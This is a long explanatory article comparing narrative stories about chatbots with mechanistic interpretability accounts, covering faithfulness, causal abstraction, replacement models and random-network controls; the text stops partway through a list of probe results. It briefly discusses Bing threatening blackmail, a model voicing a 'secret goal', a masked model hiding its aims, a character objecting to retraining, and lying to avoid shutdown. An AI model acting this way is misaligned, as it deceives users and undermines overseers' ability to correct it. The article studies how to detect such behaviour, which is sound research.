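# Faithfulness of Interpretability Explanations, and Whether They Can Replace Narrative Accounts of AI Models

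## Narrative accounts of AI models and the mechanistic alternative

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a string of tokens (words and pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program then draws one of them, adds it to the string and runs the network again. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots work this way. When a chatbot does something surprising, people tend to explain it with a narrative account, which is a story about a character, a motive or a belief. They might say that the chatbot was playing the villain, wanted to survive or thought it was in a simulation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, look for a mechanistic account, which traces the computation inside the network from input to output. Mechanistic accounts are based on measurements,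 but like narrative accounts, they can be convincing and wrong.

The game of twenty questions illustrates the two kinds of account. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks it yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object, such as a teapot. The natural story is that it picked the teapot at the start, kept the choice to itself and answered truthfully. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues instead that nothing in the procedure fixes an object at the start. At each turn the network produces an answer that fits the earlier ones, and at the end it names an object that fits them all.

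Shanahan and colleagues also describe a way to tell the explanations apart. Many chat programs let the user regenerate the last reply. A chatbot that had already chosen a teapot would name it again, whereas one that makes up the object on the spot would sometimes name something else, such as a kettle. They say that different objects do turn up, though they offer the case as an illustration, not a measured experiment. A different object is evidence that the chatbot had not settled on one, but getting the teapot every time does not show that it had, because it might just give "teapot" a very high probability at the end. They also point out that a chatbot with a hidden scratchpad could write the object down before the first question, which would make the story true.

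### The main narrative accounts

The loosest narrative accounts describe models with everyday words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", which are hard to avoid. Shanahan and colleagues concede that more exact substitutes make for clumsy prose, but warn that reading these words literally exaggerates how much the systems resemble people. Even used loosely, the words imply behavior that can be checked. A system that believes something should act on it however the question is phrased, so inconsistency counts against the belief. A system that wants something should try another way when the first is blocked. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report that Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its written reasoning, but its answer began with "No", called the sum incorrect, and reversed itself a line later,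 which makes it hard to say what the model believed.

The simulator view holds that the network works out how a text would continue, and that any beliefs, wants or goals belong to characters in the text. A writer using the name Janus presented this view in the essay "Simulators" in September 2022. In *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci describe how Janus replaced earlier theorists' picture of advanced AI as an agent, an oracle or a genie with that of a simulator that produces many "simulacra". If this view is right, goals should change when the text changes, and no preference should appear where no character holds it.

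An experiment by Marks and colleagues bears on that prediction because it compares a chatbot with the base model it was built from. Pretraining on an enormous collection of text produces a base model, which only predicts text. Post-training then adjusts the base model so that it replies as a helpful assistant, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of replies guide the changes. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message written as if by a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant working out the odds of a dice roll, one of the model's most preferred tasks, and tails meant writing a script to poison a city's water, one of its least preferred. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The model still leaned towards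 the preferred task across 50 variants, which included other tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, while the base model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically stayed near even odds. The result of a user's coin toss should not depend on the assistant's preferences, so in this experiment the simulator view fits the base model better than it fits the finished chatbot.

Shanahan and colleagues turn the simulator view into advice about how to talk about chatbots. They suggest that a chatbot plays a part, more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor with a script, because it starts with many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. These characters come from the training text, which is full of jilted lovers and machines that turn on their makers, so a conversation that drifts towards either plot tends to produce the matching character. In February 2023, Microsoft's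 Bing chatbot professed love to one user and threatened blackmail.

The role-play view makes unusually specific predictions about falsehoods. A chatbot that merely makes things up will give widely different answers when the user regenerates a reply. One that plays an honest person with old information will repeat the same error. For example, a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final will keep naming France as champions. A chatbot that plays a swindler may be just as consistent within a conversation, but it will fit its lies to what each listener knows, so a tester who poses as two different car buyers can catch it. A goal that persisted through every change of character would count against the view, because Shanahan and colleagues deny that anything behind the characters has an agenda. Their argument covers only base models, and they say the effect of further training is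 unclear.

Marks and colleagues apply the idea to finished chatbots. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to portray many characters, and post-training selects and refines one, the Assistant. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal of AIs in stories about AI takeover. They find it very implausible that post-training rewarded a desire to make paperclips, and infer that the network supplied the goal that a secretive AI has in such stories.

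Behaviour unlike that of any person or character in the training text would count against this account. Chatbots do sometimes behave this way, such as when they have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues attribute these errors to the author rather than the character, just as a novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write scientists who think so too. The reply is fair, but it makes the account harder to refute, because much inhuman behaviour can be explained as the author portraying the character badly.

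Some narrative accounts, called archetypal accounts, rely on a stock figure such as the villain, the trickster or the masked monster. One example is the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's wicked double in Nintendo's video games. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) claims that training a model to have a good property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. It gives three reasons: text that states a rule often goes on to show someone breaking it, a full description of a character only has to be reversed to describe its opposite, and plots pair heroes with villains. Nardo also conjectures that conversations drift towards the villain and stay there, because a wicked character may be polite for a while but a polite character is never abusive. A single abusive line therefore rules out the polite character, while the wicked one remains possible however many polite lines appear.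 Nardo cites Bing conversations that fit this conjecture, but they come from a list of the chatbot's misbehaviour, which is unlikely to include conversations that recovered.

Readers of the post also pointed out that its reasoning does not make a switch to the bad character inevitable. Suppose the good character always says A, the bad one says A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a probability of one half. After *n* turns of A, the probability of the bad character has fallen to 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), and the chance that B ever appears is only one half. Another reader showed that part of the argument still holds for a model with limited memory. If the model can look back over only ten turns, that probability never falls below 1/1025, so B must eventually appear in an endless conversation. If the bad character then sticks to B, the model never returns to the good one. Nardo accepted that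 the switch is not inevitable, since a chatbot may also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. A later post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, exempts simple traits when the training text already contains both the trait and its opposite. A villain who reforms, or training that left the opposite trait no easier to elicit, would count against Nardo's conjecture. Nardo calls the explanation mechanistic, but it consists of arguments about plots and probabilities and includes no measurements from inside a network.

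The image of a language model as a masked monster began at the end of December 2022, when a Twitter user, @TetraspaceWest, posted two sketches of a shoggoth, a shapeless creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. One was labeled "GPT-3", the name of an OpenAI language model. The other, labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF", wore a small smiling mask on one tentacle. The RLHF Book, an online text on the training method, shows how a version from February 2023 became a diagram in which the monster represents pretraining, a small human face represents fine-tuning on examples, and the smile represents RLHF. *Meme in AI* (O'Toole, 2024) reproduces the explanation the creator gave the *New York Times*, that the shoggoth represents something that thinks in a way humans do not understand, and that it need not be evil or sentient.

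Understood this way, the shoggoth image predicts very little. Marks and colleagues discuss a stronger version, in which the network has alien aims, plays the Assistant to serve them, and might drop the role in an unfamiliar situation. Signs of a coherent agenda outside the chat format would support this version. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued with the file data of a programmer's notebook, much as a base model would. Marks and colleagues count such results against the strong version. No transcript could rule out a shoggoth that hides its aims perfectly, so evidence about that possibility would have to come from inside the network.

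### Looking inside the network

A language model consists of stacked layers. Each layer takes lists of numbers from the layer below and passes new lists to the layer above. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. In "she rowed to the bank", the activation at "bank" may reflect little more than the word itself in the early layers, then represent a riverbank in later layers, after the network has combined it with "rowed".

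*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains what it would take to interpret a single number in such a list. The number stands for blue if it is large whenever the text has the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and if changing it pushes the output towards or away from blue things. Often, though, one number responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations (particular mixtures of the numbers) that each stand for one concept.

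A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a known property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a reply is deceptive. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands, without needing a list of properties in advance. Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and others at Anthropic, whose SAE yielded features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that respond to those traits in ordinary human writing. Barez and colleagues caution that many SAE features may have no causal role, or may be illusory.

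Researchers test whether a feature matters through an intervention, in which they change the model's internal state and check whether the output changes as they expected. Steering is an intervention that adds a chosen direction to the activations. When Templeton's group added the sycophancy feature, the chatbot began to flatter. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers say carries out one behaviour. A much-studied circuit in the small model GPT-2 fills in the last word of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The right word is "Mary". Some of the circuit's components detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from that name, and others copy the remaining name.

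### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation that cites features and circuits looks scientific, which makes it easier to believe whether or not it is right. Researchers had often conflated how convincing an explanation is to people with how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls the first plausibility and the second faithfulness, and treats them separately.

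An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an add-on program that learns from human-written explanations to justify a model's decisions in prose. Its explanations will resemble those people give, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the model did. Conversely, a complete list of the multiplications behind one output is perfectly faithful, but no reader would find it illuminating. Barez and colleagues also note that networks may use concepts for which people have no words, so an accurate description could sound like nonsense.

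Usefulness does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words on which a model based its decision, but in fact highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions even though every highlight misstates the model's reasons. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. Confusing these qualities can do harm. A judge who sees a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend, together with a plausible explanation, will take the explanation for the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case if the explanation is unfaithful.

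Nobody can test faithfulness by reading explanations and keeping the ones that sound right. Anyone who could judge faithfulness that way would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some input on which it fails. The practical question is how far the explanation holds, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Narrative accounts tend to sound plausible because they use the concepts with which people explain one another. Their plausibility does not make them false, but it is not evidence that they are true.

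### What it takes to displace a story

A mechanistic account displaces a narrative one when the two predict different results for some test and the result supports the mechanistic account. Finding a feature or a circuit is not enough. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users, and researchers find a sycophancy feature that is active whenever it does so. Anyone who thinks the chatbot is playing a flatterer would have expected such a feature. Suppose instead that they find a component that makes agreeable words more likely after any exclamation mark. A chatbot playing a flatterer would also flatter users who don't use exclamation marks, but the component would not produce that flattery. Running the chatbot on messages without exclamation marks could settle which account is right.

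*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on systems that translate activations into sentences, states that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it, because a check that cannot fail would pass almost anything. This applies to mechanistic accounts as well as narrative ones. If a circuit diagram leaves so much unexplained that every failed prediction can be attributed to the remainder, it is as impossible to refute as a story about a monster that never shows itself.

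Such a test can end in three ways. The mechanistic account may replace the story. For example, if a regenerated reply names a kettle instead of the secret teapot, the story of a secret object gives way to an account in which the model makes up its answers on the spot. The mechanistic account may instead support the story and make it more specific. Marks and colleagues interpret research on emergent misalignment this way, because a feature for morally dubious characters controlled much of the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. Or the test may leave the question undecided, because both accounts predicted the result or the measurement was too weak to separate them. In the coin-toss experiment, for example, the preference that appeared in the user's message could belong to the network itself or to an Assistant character that also influences text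 outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations decide between such readings.

### The case for keeping the stories

Narrative accounts take almost no effort to produce, while a mechanistic analysis takes computing power and a good deal of skilled labour. Barez and colleagues also note that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. Behaviour that unfolds over a long reply remains hard to trace. Someone who has to decide this afternoon whether to let a chatbot send email has no practical way to reason about it except in terms of its character.

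Narrative accounts can also be used to predict how a model will behave. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. This is easier to explain if the model is like an author learning about a character than if training only drills it in the replies it has seen. Marks and colleagues fitted the result into their account afterwards, which supports the account less than predicting the result would have. But they also use the account to make predictions. They reason that a character that objects to harmful requests should also object to retraining that would make it comply.

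A story may also be correct at a higher level than the circuit. Someone who says that a chess program is protecting its queen does not contradict someone who lists the program's arithmetic. For role-play, Shanahan and colleagues want only a vocabulary that is high-level enough to be useful and still true to the implementation, and they take no position on whether a network explicitly represents its characters. Marks and colleagues argue that networks do represent the Assistant's traits, with the same features that they use for people in ordinary text. They caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier for current tools to read than anything a model learned later, in which case researchers would find the familiar characters and miss anything else the model represents.

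## Theory: what makes an explanation faithful, and whether only one can be

A short account of a network can fit the behaviour seen so far without correctly summarising the network's computation, even if it mentions features and circuits. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an account does summarise the computation correctly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues develop it in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), where they warn interpretability researchers against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

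### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction treats both the network and its explanation as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. The network's variables are its activations, which are too numerous for anyone to follow. The explanation is a simple algorithm with a few understandable variables. Researchers match each internal variable of the algorithm to a location in the network, such as a group of numbers in one layer. The algorithm explains the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching location in the network.

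Researchers make these changes with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, and copy the state of the location. Then they run it on another input, the base, paste in the copied state, and let the rest of the network finish. They also make the same swap in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree:

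IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)]

Here n is the number of swaps, N(b, s) is the network's output on base b after a swap from source s, A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the same swap, and the bracket is 1 when the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. At 100%, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network for the swaps tested. Researchers studying large language models usually aim for an approximate match, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out.

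Geiger and colleagues illustrate a perfect score with a tiny network they wired by hand. It takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and checks whether the two results are the same. Suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the output is "false". Suppose the source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, so its first pair does not match. Pasting that result into the base makes both results "no match", so the algorithm's output changes to "true", and so does the network's. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, and swapping both results at once gives 81³, or 531,441, combinations. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

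### A network that adds three numbers

A high score means little if other explanations would have scored just as well. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers, an example that also illustrates this problem. Suppose a network computes a + b + c and stores a partial sum at some location partway through. One hypothesis is that the location stores a + b, and another is that it stores b + c.

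Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). If the location stores a + b, the swap brings in 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the base's c, which is 3, to get 12. If the location stores b + c, the swap brings in 5 + 6 = 11, and the network adds the base's a, which is 1, to get 12 again. A network that outputs 12 therefore passes the test for both hypotheses. Changing the source to (4, 5, 7) separates them, because the first still predicts 12 and the second predicts 13.

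| What the location stores | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 | 18 |

With the source (4, 5, 7), b + c and a + c predict the same output, but with (4, 6, 8), every hypothesis in the table predicts a different one. In general, a + b and b + c predict the same output whenever a and c change by the same amount between base and source. If researchers draw the numbers in both inputs at random from 1 to 10, this happens in only about 7% of swaps. But if every source raised all three numbers by the same amount, all three partial-sum hypotheses would score 100% on a network that stored any one of them. Researchers who report an IIA therefore have to describe the swaps they used to measure it.

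Unlike a probe, a swap still shows whether the network uses a location. If the network didn't use it, the swap would leave the output at 6, the sum for the base input.

A variable rarely corresponds to its own group of neurons, so researchers often use distributed alignment search. This method learns a rotation of the activation space, which lets a variable correspond to a mixture of many neurons' values. It adjusts the rotation until swaps along the new axes change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger applied it to the addition problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then searched each of its 12 layers for the separate numbers, the three partial sums and the total.

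Up to layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could locate each of the three numbers separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the total remained. In between, no partial sum fitted all the swaps. The sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second. They conclude that in these layers the model represents different quantities for different inputs, so "it adds the first two, then the third" is only partly true.

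The hypothesis that a location stores the total scored 100% in every layer, including the early ones, where the model had not added anything. Pîslar and colleagues swapped 256 dimensions, which carried enough information about the source for the model to output the source's answer. They call this hypothesis trivial because it amounts to saying that something in the layer determines the output. They describe a trade-off between a hypothesis's strength (how many inputs it explains with some internal structure) and its faithfulness, measured by IIA. To address this, they combine hypotheses, using different ones for different inputs and leaving some inputs without any internal explanation. The combined models explained more inputs at every level of faithfulness.

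Researchers still use IIA. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year.

### Several explanations of one network

Two explanations can differ without contradicting each other. Geiger and colleagues give the example of bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbours and swapping those in the wrong order. One causal model of it includes every comparison, another includes only the list after each pass, and a third only the unsorted and sorted lists. The second and third are each a correct abstraction of the one before. A story about a chatbot's character and a diagram of its circuits could be related in the same way.

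Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for explanations that do conflict. They count two explanations as incompatible if both are meant to explain the same behaviour using the same method of simplification, but they give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the model. They call a method "identifiable", a term from statistics, if its criteria allow only one explanation.

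Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which they trained to compute XOR. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute it, such as checking that "at least one input is 1, but not both" or that "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". The network was small enough to search exhaustively by computer, and they searched it in two ways.

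One search started from circuits. It cut the network down to each possible subset of its parts and found 85 subsets that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. It then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values were consistent with the neuron's activations. Each circuit had about 536 such sets of labels on average. The other search started from algorithms and looked for locations where swaps gave an IIA of 100%. With only two candidate algorithms, it found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm. In total, the network had more than 45,000 explanations that passed the tests, most of them incompatible with one another.

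As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one match between an algorithm and a location, and none had only one circuit with only one interpretation. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

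These totals overstate how much the algorithms differ across explanations, because they count the same algorithm again for each place it appears. A network with spare neurons may carry out a step twice, in which case two circuits that each work alone could both be genuine. But the XOR network also passed the swap test for two different algorithms, and redundancy does not establish which one it uses when nobody is intervening.

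It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models, which are far larger and learn from far more varied data. Méloux and colleagues trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, the only part they could search. They accept that the problem might shrink in large models, but think anyone who claims it does needs to show why.

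### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues identify a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). To swap a variable such as a + b, researchers need a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back again. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which is a linear map. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and if researchers may use any reversible map they like, the test stops ruling anything out. Sutter and colleagues prove that an algorithm and a network that solve the same task can then always be matched perfectly, provided that five assumptions hold:

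- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, for each possible output, some activation would lead to that output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task, so it already agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

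The addition network shows why the theorem is plausible. If a layer's activation is different for every choice of a, b and c, then the activation identifies all three numbers. A flexible enough map can turn it into a + b, b + c or any other function of them, whether or not the network computes that quantity. After a swap, the map only has to translate the new value back into an activation from which the later layers will produce the predicted answer. By the third assumption, such an activation exists, so the swap succeeds even though the adding happened in the map.

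Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely meet the second assumption before training if they compute with unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory because a language model's last layer may be unable to make some words the most likely choice, but this seems to be rare in practice.

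A proof that a map exists does not mean anyone can find it, so they also tried to learn such maps from data. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and the task from the "Mary and John" example, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Only the two larger of the four model sizes learned the task. Yet with a flexible map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with an IIA of 100%. These models had random weights and could not do the task, so the match cannot show how they did it.

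The flexible maps sometimes failed. On the pair-comparison task, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that copies the first item and works out the answer in one further step. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that the network held the necessary information but that their map was too small to extract it.

### How researchers can narrow the choice

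The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, a flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A linear map's score rose roughly as the model's performance did, as expected if the test measures something the model has learned.

This remedy assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Geiger and colleagues also object to building that assumption into the theory, because it could hide real structure. The remedy doesn't fully remove the problem either. Sutter and colleagues found cases in which even a linear map gave a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map itself had learned some of the task. A similar debate about how complex a probe should be was never settled.

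Researchers can also test a map on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, its IIA was low on sentences with entirely different names. The map had learned something about those particular training names rather than a general way of reading the sentence pattern. The new inputs have to differ in a relevant way, though. The same kind of map did well on new sentences that reused the old names, so an ordinary split into training and test data would not have exposed this failure.

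Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest using stricter criteria, which also require an explanation to justify what it leaves out, or combining several independent tests.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which rest on different quantities but predict the same motions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this kind of explanation. Makelov and others objected that swaps can activate pathways that lie dormant in normal use, which would make an explanation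 misleading. Wu and others replied, among other things, that the explanation still predicted what the interventions would do.

Whether that reply is enough depends on what someone wants to know. An engineer who wants a chatbot to flatter less can use any explanation that reliably identifies what to change, but someone who asks whether a chatbot hid a goal needs to know which computation took place. If two explanations pass every test and only one includes a variable for the hidden goal, the tests don't settle whether the chatbot hid a goal.

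### A readable copy that works differently

Besides writing down algorithms themselves, researchers can train a replacement model, a more readable network that imitates parts of the original, and explain that instead. Replacement models are often built from transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, using as few active features as possible. Attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, often use replacement models.

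An SAE only describes what an activation contains, but a transcoder stands in for a computation, and it may compute the same result in another way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, demonstrates this with a network that makes every number in a list positive. For each number x, it computes

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The original treats each number in the list separately. A transcoder that Olah trained on random lists learned almost exactly the same method.

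Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that responded to this list and reproduced it whole. This happened because the transcoder is under pressure to use few features, and memorising the list takes one active feature instead of the three that the original method needs, one for each 1. The transcoder's other features shifted so that they stayed off for the repeated list.

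On that list, the transcoder and the original give the same output, but they depend on the input differently. If the first number is raised slightly, only the first output changes in the original. In the transcoder, all three outputs change, because the memorised feature responds to the first three numbers together and adds the same amount to each output. Anyone using the transcoder to explain the model would wrongly conclude that the model can recognise a special list.

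Olah raises the risk that a replacement of this kind will make wrong predictions for inputs unlike those in its training data, but does not measure how often this happens in language models. Replacing a model one layer at a time gives some protection, because the copy must then agree with the original after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after every step would probably be the same program. But the toy transcoder still diverged from the original within a single layer.

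Olah also tried a partial remedy, which was to penalise differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty removed the memorised feature, but some other features remained slightly off. A transcoder might also satisfy the penalty without copying the mechanism, and Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where one neuron often serves several features and blurs the table. Olah asks readers to treat all the note's claims with low confidence, but one clear example is enough to show that matching outputs does not guarantee a matching mechanism.

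### Faithfulness at every step

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that even if many explanations fit one network, there is a fact about which are faithful. They reason that a network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities from its training data, and that its internal structure reflects them. They call the ideal account of a model's behaviour in terms of that structure its "ur-explanation". Human explanations can then be closer to or further from it.

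They distinguish two standards. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate states it predicts at each layer closely match the model's activations there. Two of the XOR recipes would be equally faithful by the first standard, but they use different intermediate steps, so the second could distinguish them.

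Claims of explanatory faithfulness can also be refuted, because an explanation that specifies a state at every layer can be wrong at any of them. Researchers can read and change a network's activations more precisely than any biologist can with a brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be detailed enough to run, like a sketch of a computer program.

Their definition leaves some of the earlier difficulties in place. Most explanations use concepts such as "the sum of a and b", not lists of activations, so comparing an explanation with the model's activations again requires a map, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a map can make a wrong explanation appear to match. Olah's transcoder is also a problem, because it matches the original layer's output on familiar inputs and so would pass a comparison of activations after each layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say elsewhere that the causal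 structure has to match at each stage. The transcoder's does not, but a tester would have to look inside the layer to find that out.

They accept that no explanation is free of human choices. How close a match has to be, and how to measure it, depends on what the explanation is for. A safety guarantee requires more precision than a rough attempt at steering. The choice of tool also involves assumptions. For example, researchers who use a sparse autoencoder assume that features are linear and that few are active at once. An explanation can still fail a test once researchers have fixed the standard, but two teams with different standards could reach different verdicts on the same explanation.

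Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define a mechanistic explanation as one that concerns the network itself rather than the wider system around it, refers to things that exist in the network, traces an unbroken chain of causes, and can be falsified. They contrast this with explanation by purpose, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. "The chatbot lied to avoid being shut down" explains by purpose, so it is not mechanistic, but it may still be true.

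Testing such a story requires knowing what it would take for a network to represent something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the thing, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the model misrepresent the thing by inserting the information where it does not belong. To test the story that a model misbehaved because it believed it was in a simulation, researchers could train a probe to distinguish situations the model treats as simulated from those it treats as real. They could then check whether removing that information stops the misbehaviour, and whether inserting it in a real situation starts it. Success in all three tests would support the story, but success with the probe alone would not.

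All this assumes that people can understand what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a model but that no human could grasp. They conjecture, but do not prove, that humans can understand most of what matters in a model's behaviour. If the conjecture is false, a network could have a definite ur-explanation that nobody can use in place of a narrative account.

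## Checks against random models and simple baselines

Interpretability researchers can test a method by also running it on a network with random weights, which has the same layers and connections as the trained network but has learned nothing. This is called a negative control. If the method explains both networks equally well, its success is not evidence that it has found anything the trained network learned. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues tested failed such a control because they matched an algorithm to untrained models that could not do the task.

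The same control applies to mechanistic evidence about a narrative account. Suppose researchers point to a feature labelled "deception" as evidence that a chatbot was deceiving its user. If their method also finds features with convincing labels in a random network, they need evidence besides the label.

### Early controls

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of image classifiers and drew the maps again. Some methods now gave very different maps, as they should. Others still produced reasonable-looking maps that clearly outlined the object, although the network could no longer recognise it.

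A dispute followed over attention weights, the numbers that set how much a network draws on each word in its input. Researchers often treated the words with large weights as the reasons for the network's decision. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different weights could often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each input, so their result did not show that a trained model would ever produce such weights. They proposed other checks, such as giving every word the same weight. If a model does just as well with equal weights, its attention weights cannot explain much about its success. Barez and colleagues see this dispute as similar to the earlier one over saliency maps.

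Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks for probes. They assigned each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict the labels from a network's activations. The network could not have learned these labels, so a probe that predicted them well must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang recommended reporting a probe's selectivity, its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

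Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, by collecting the sentences from different datasets that activated each neuron most strongly. The sentences from one dataset often seemed to share a theme, but another dataset could suggest a different theme for the same neuron.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan covers thousands of spots, and if each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, some will pass. The neuroscientists had deliberately left out the usual correction for this.

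*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem that is harder to fix. Correcting for multiple tests removes results that are due to luck, but a probe on a random network can beat guessing without luck. Random layers scramble their input without erasing it, so "awful" and "wonderful" still produce different activations. A probe can learn to tell them apart even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

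The paper therefore compares each trained network with many random ones. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on BERT classified 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks.
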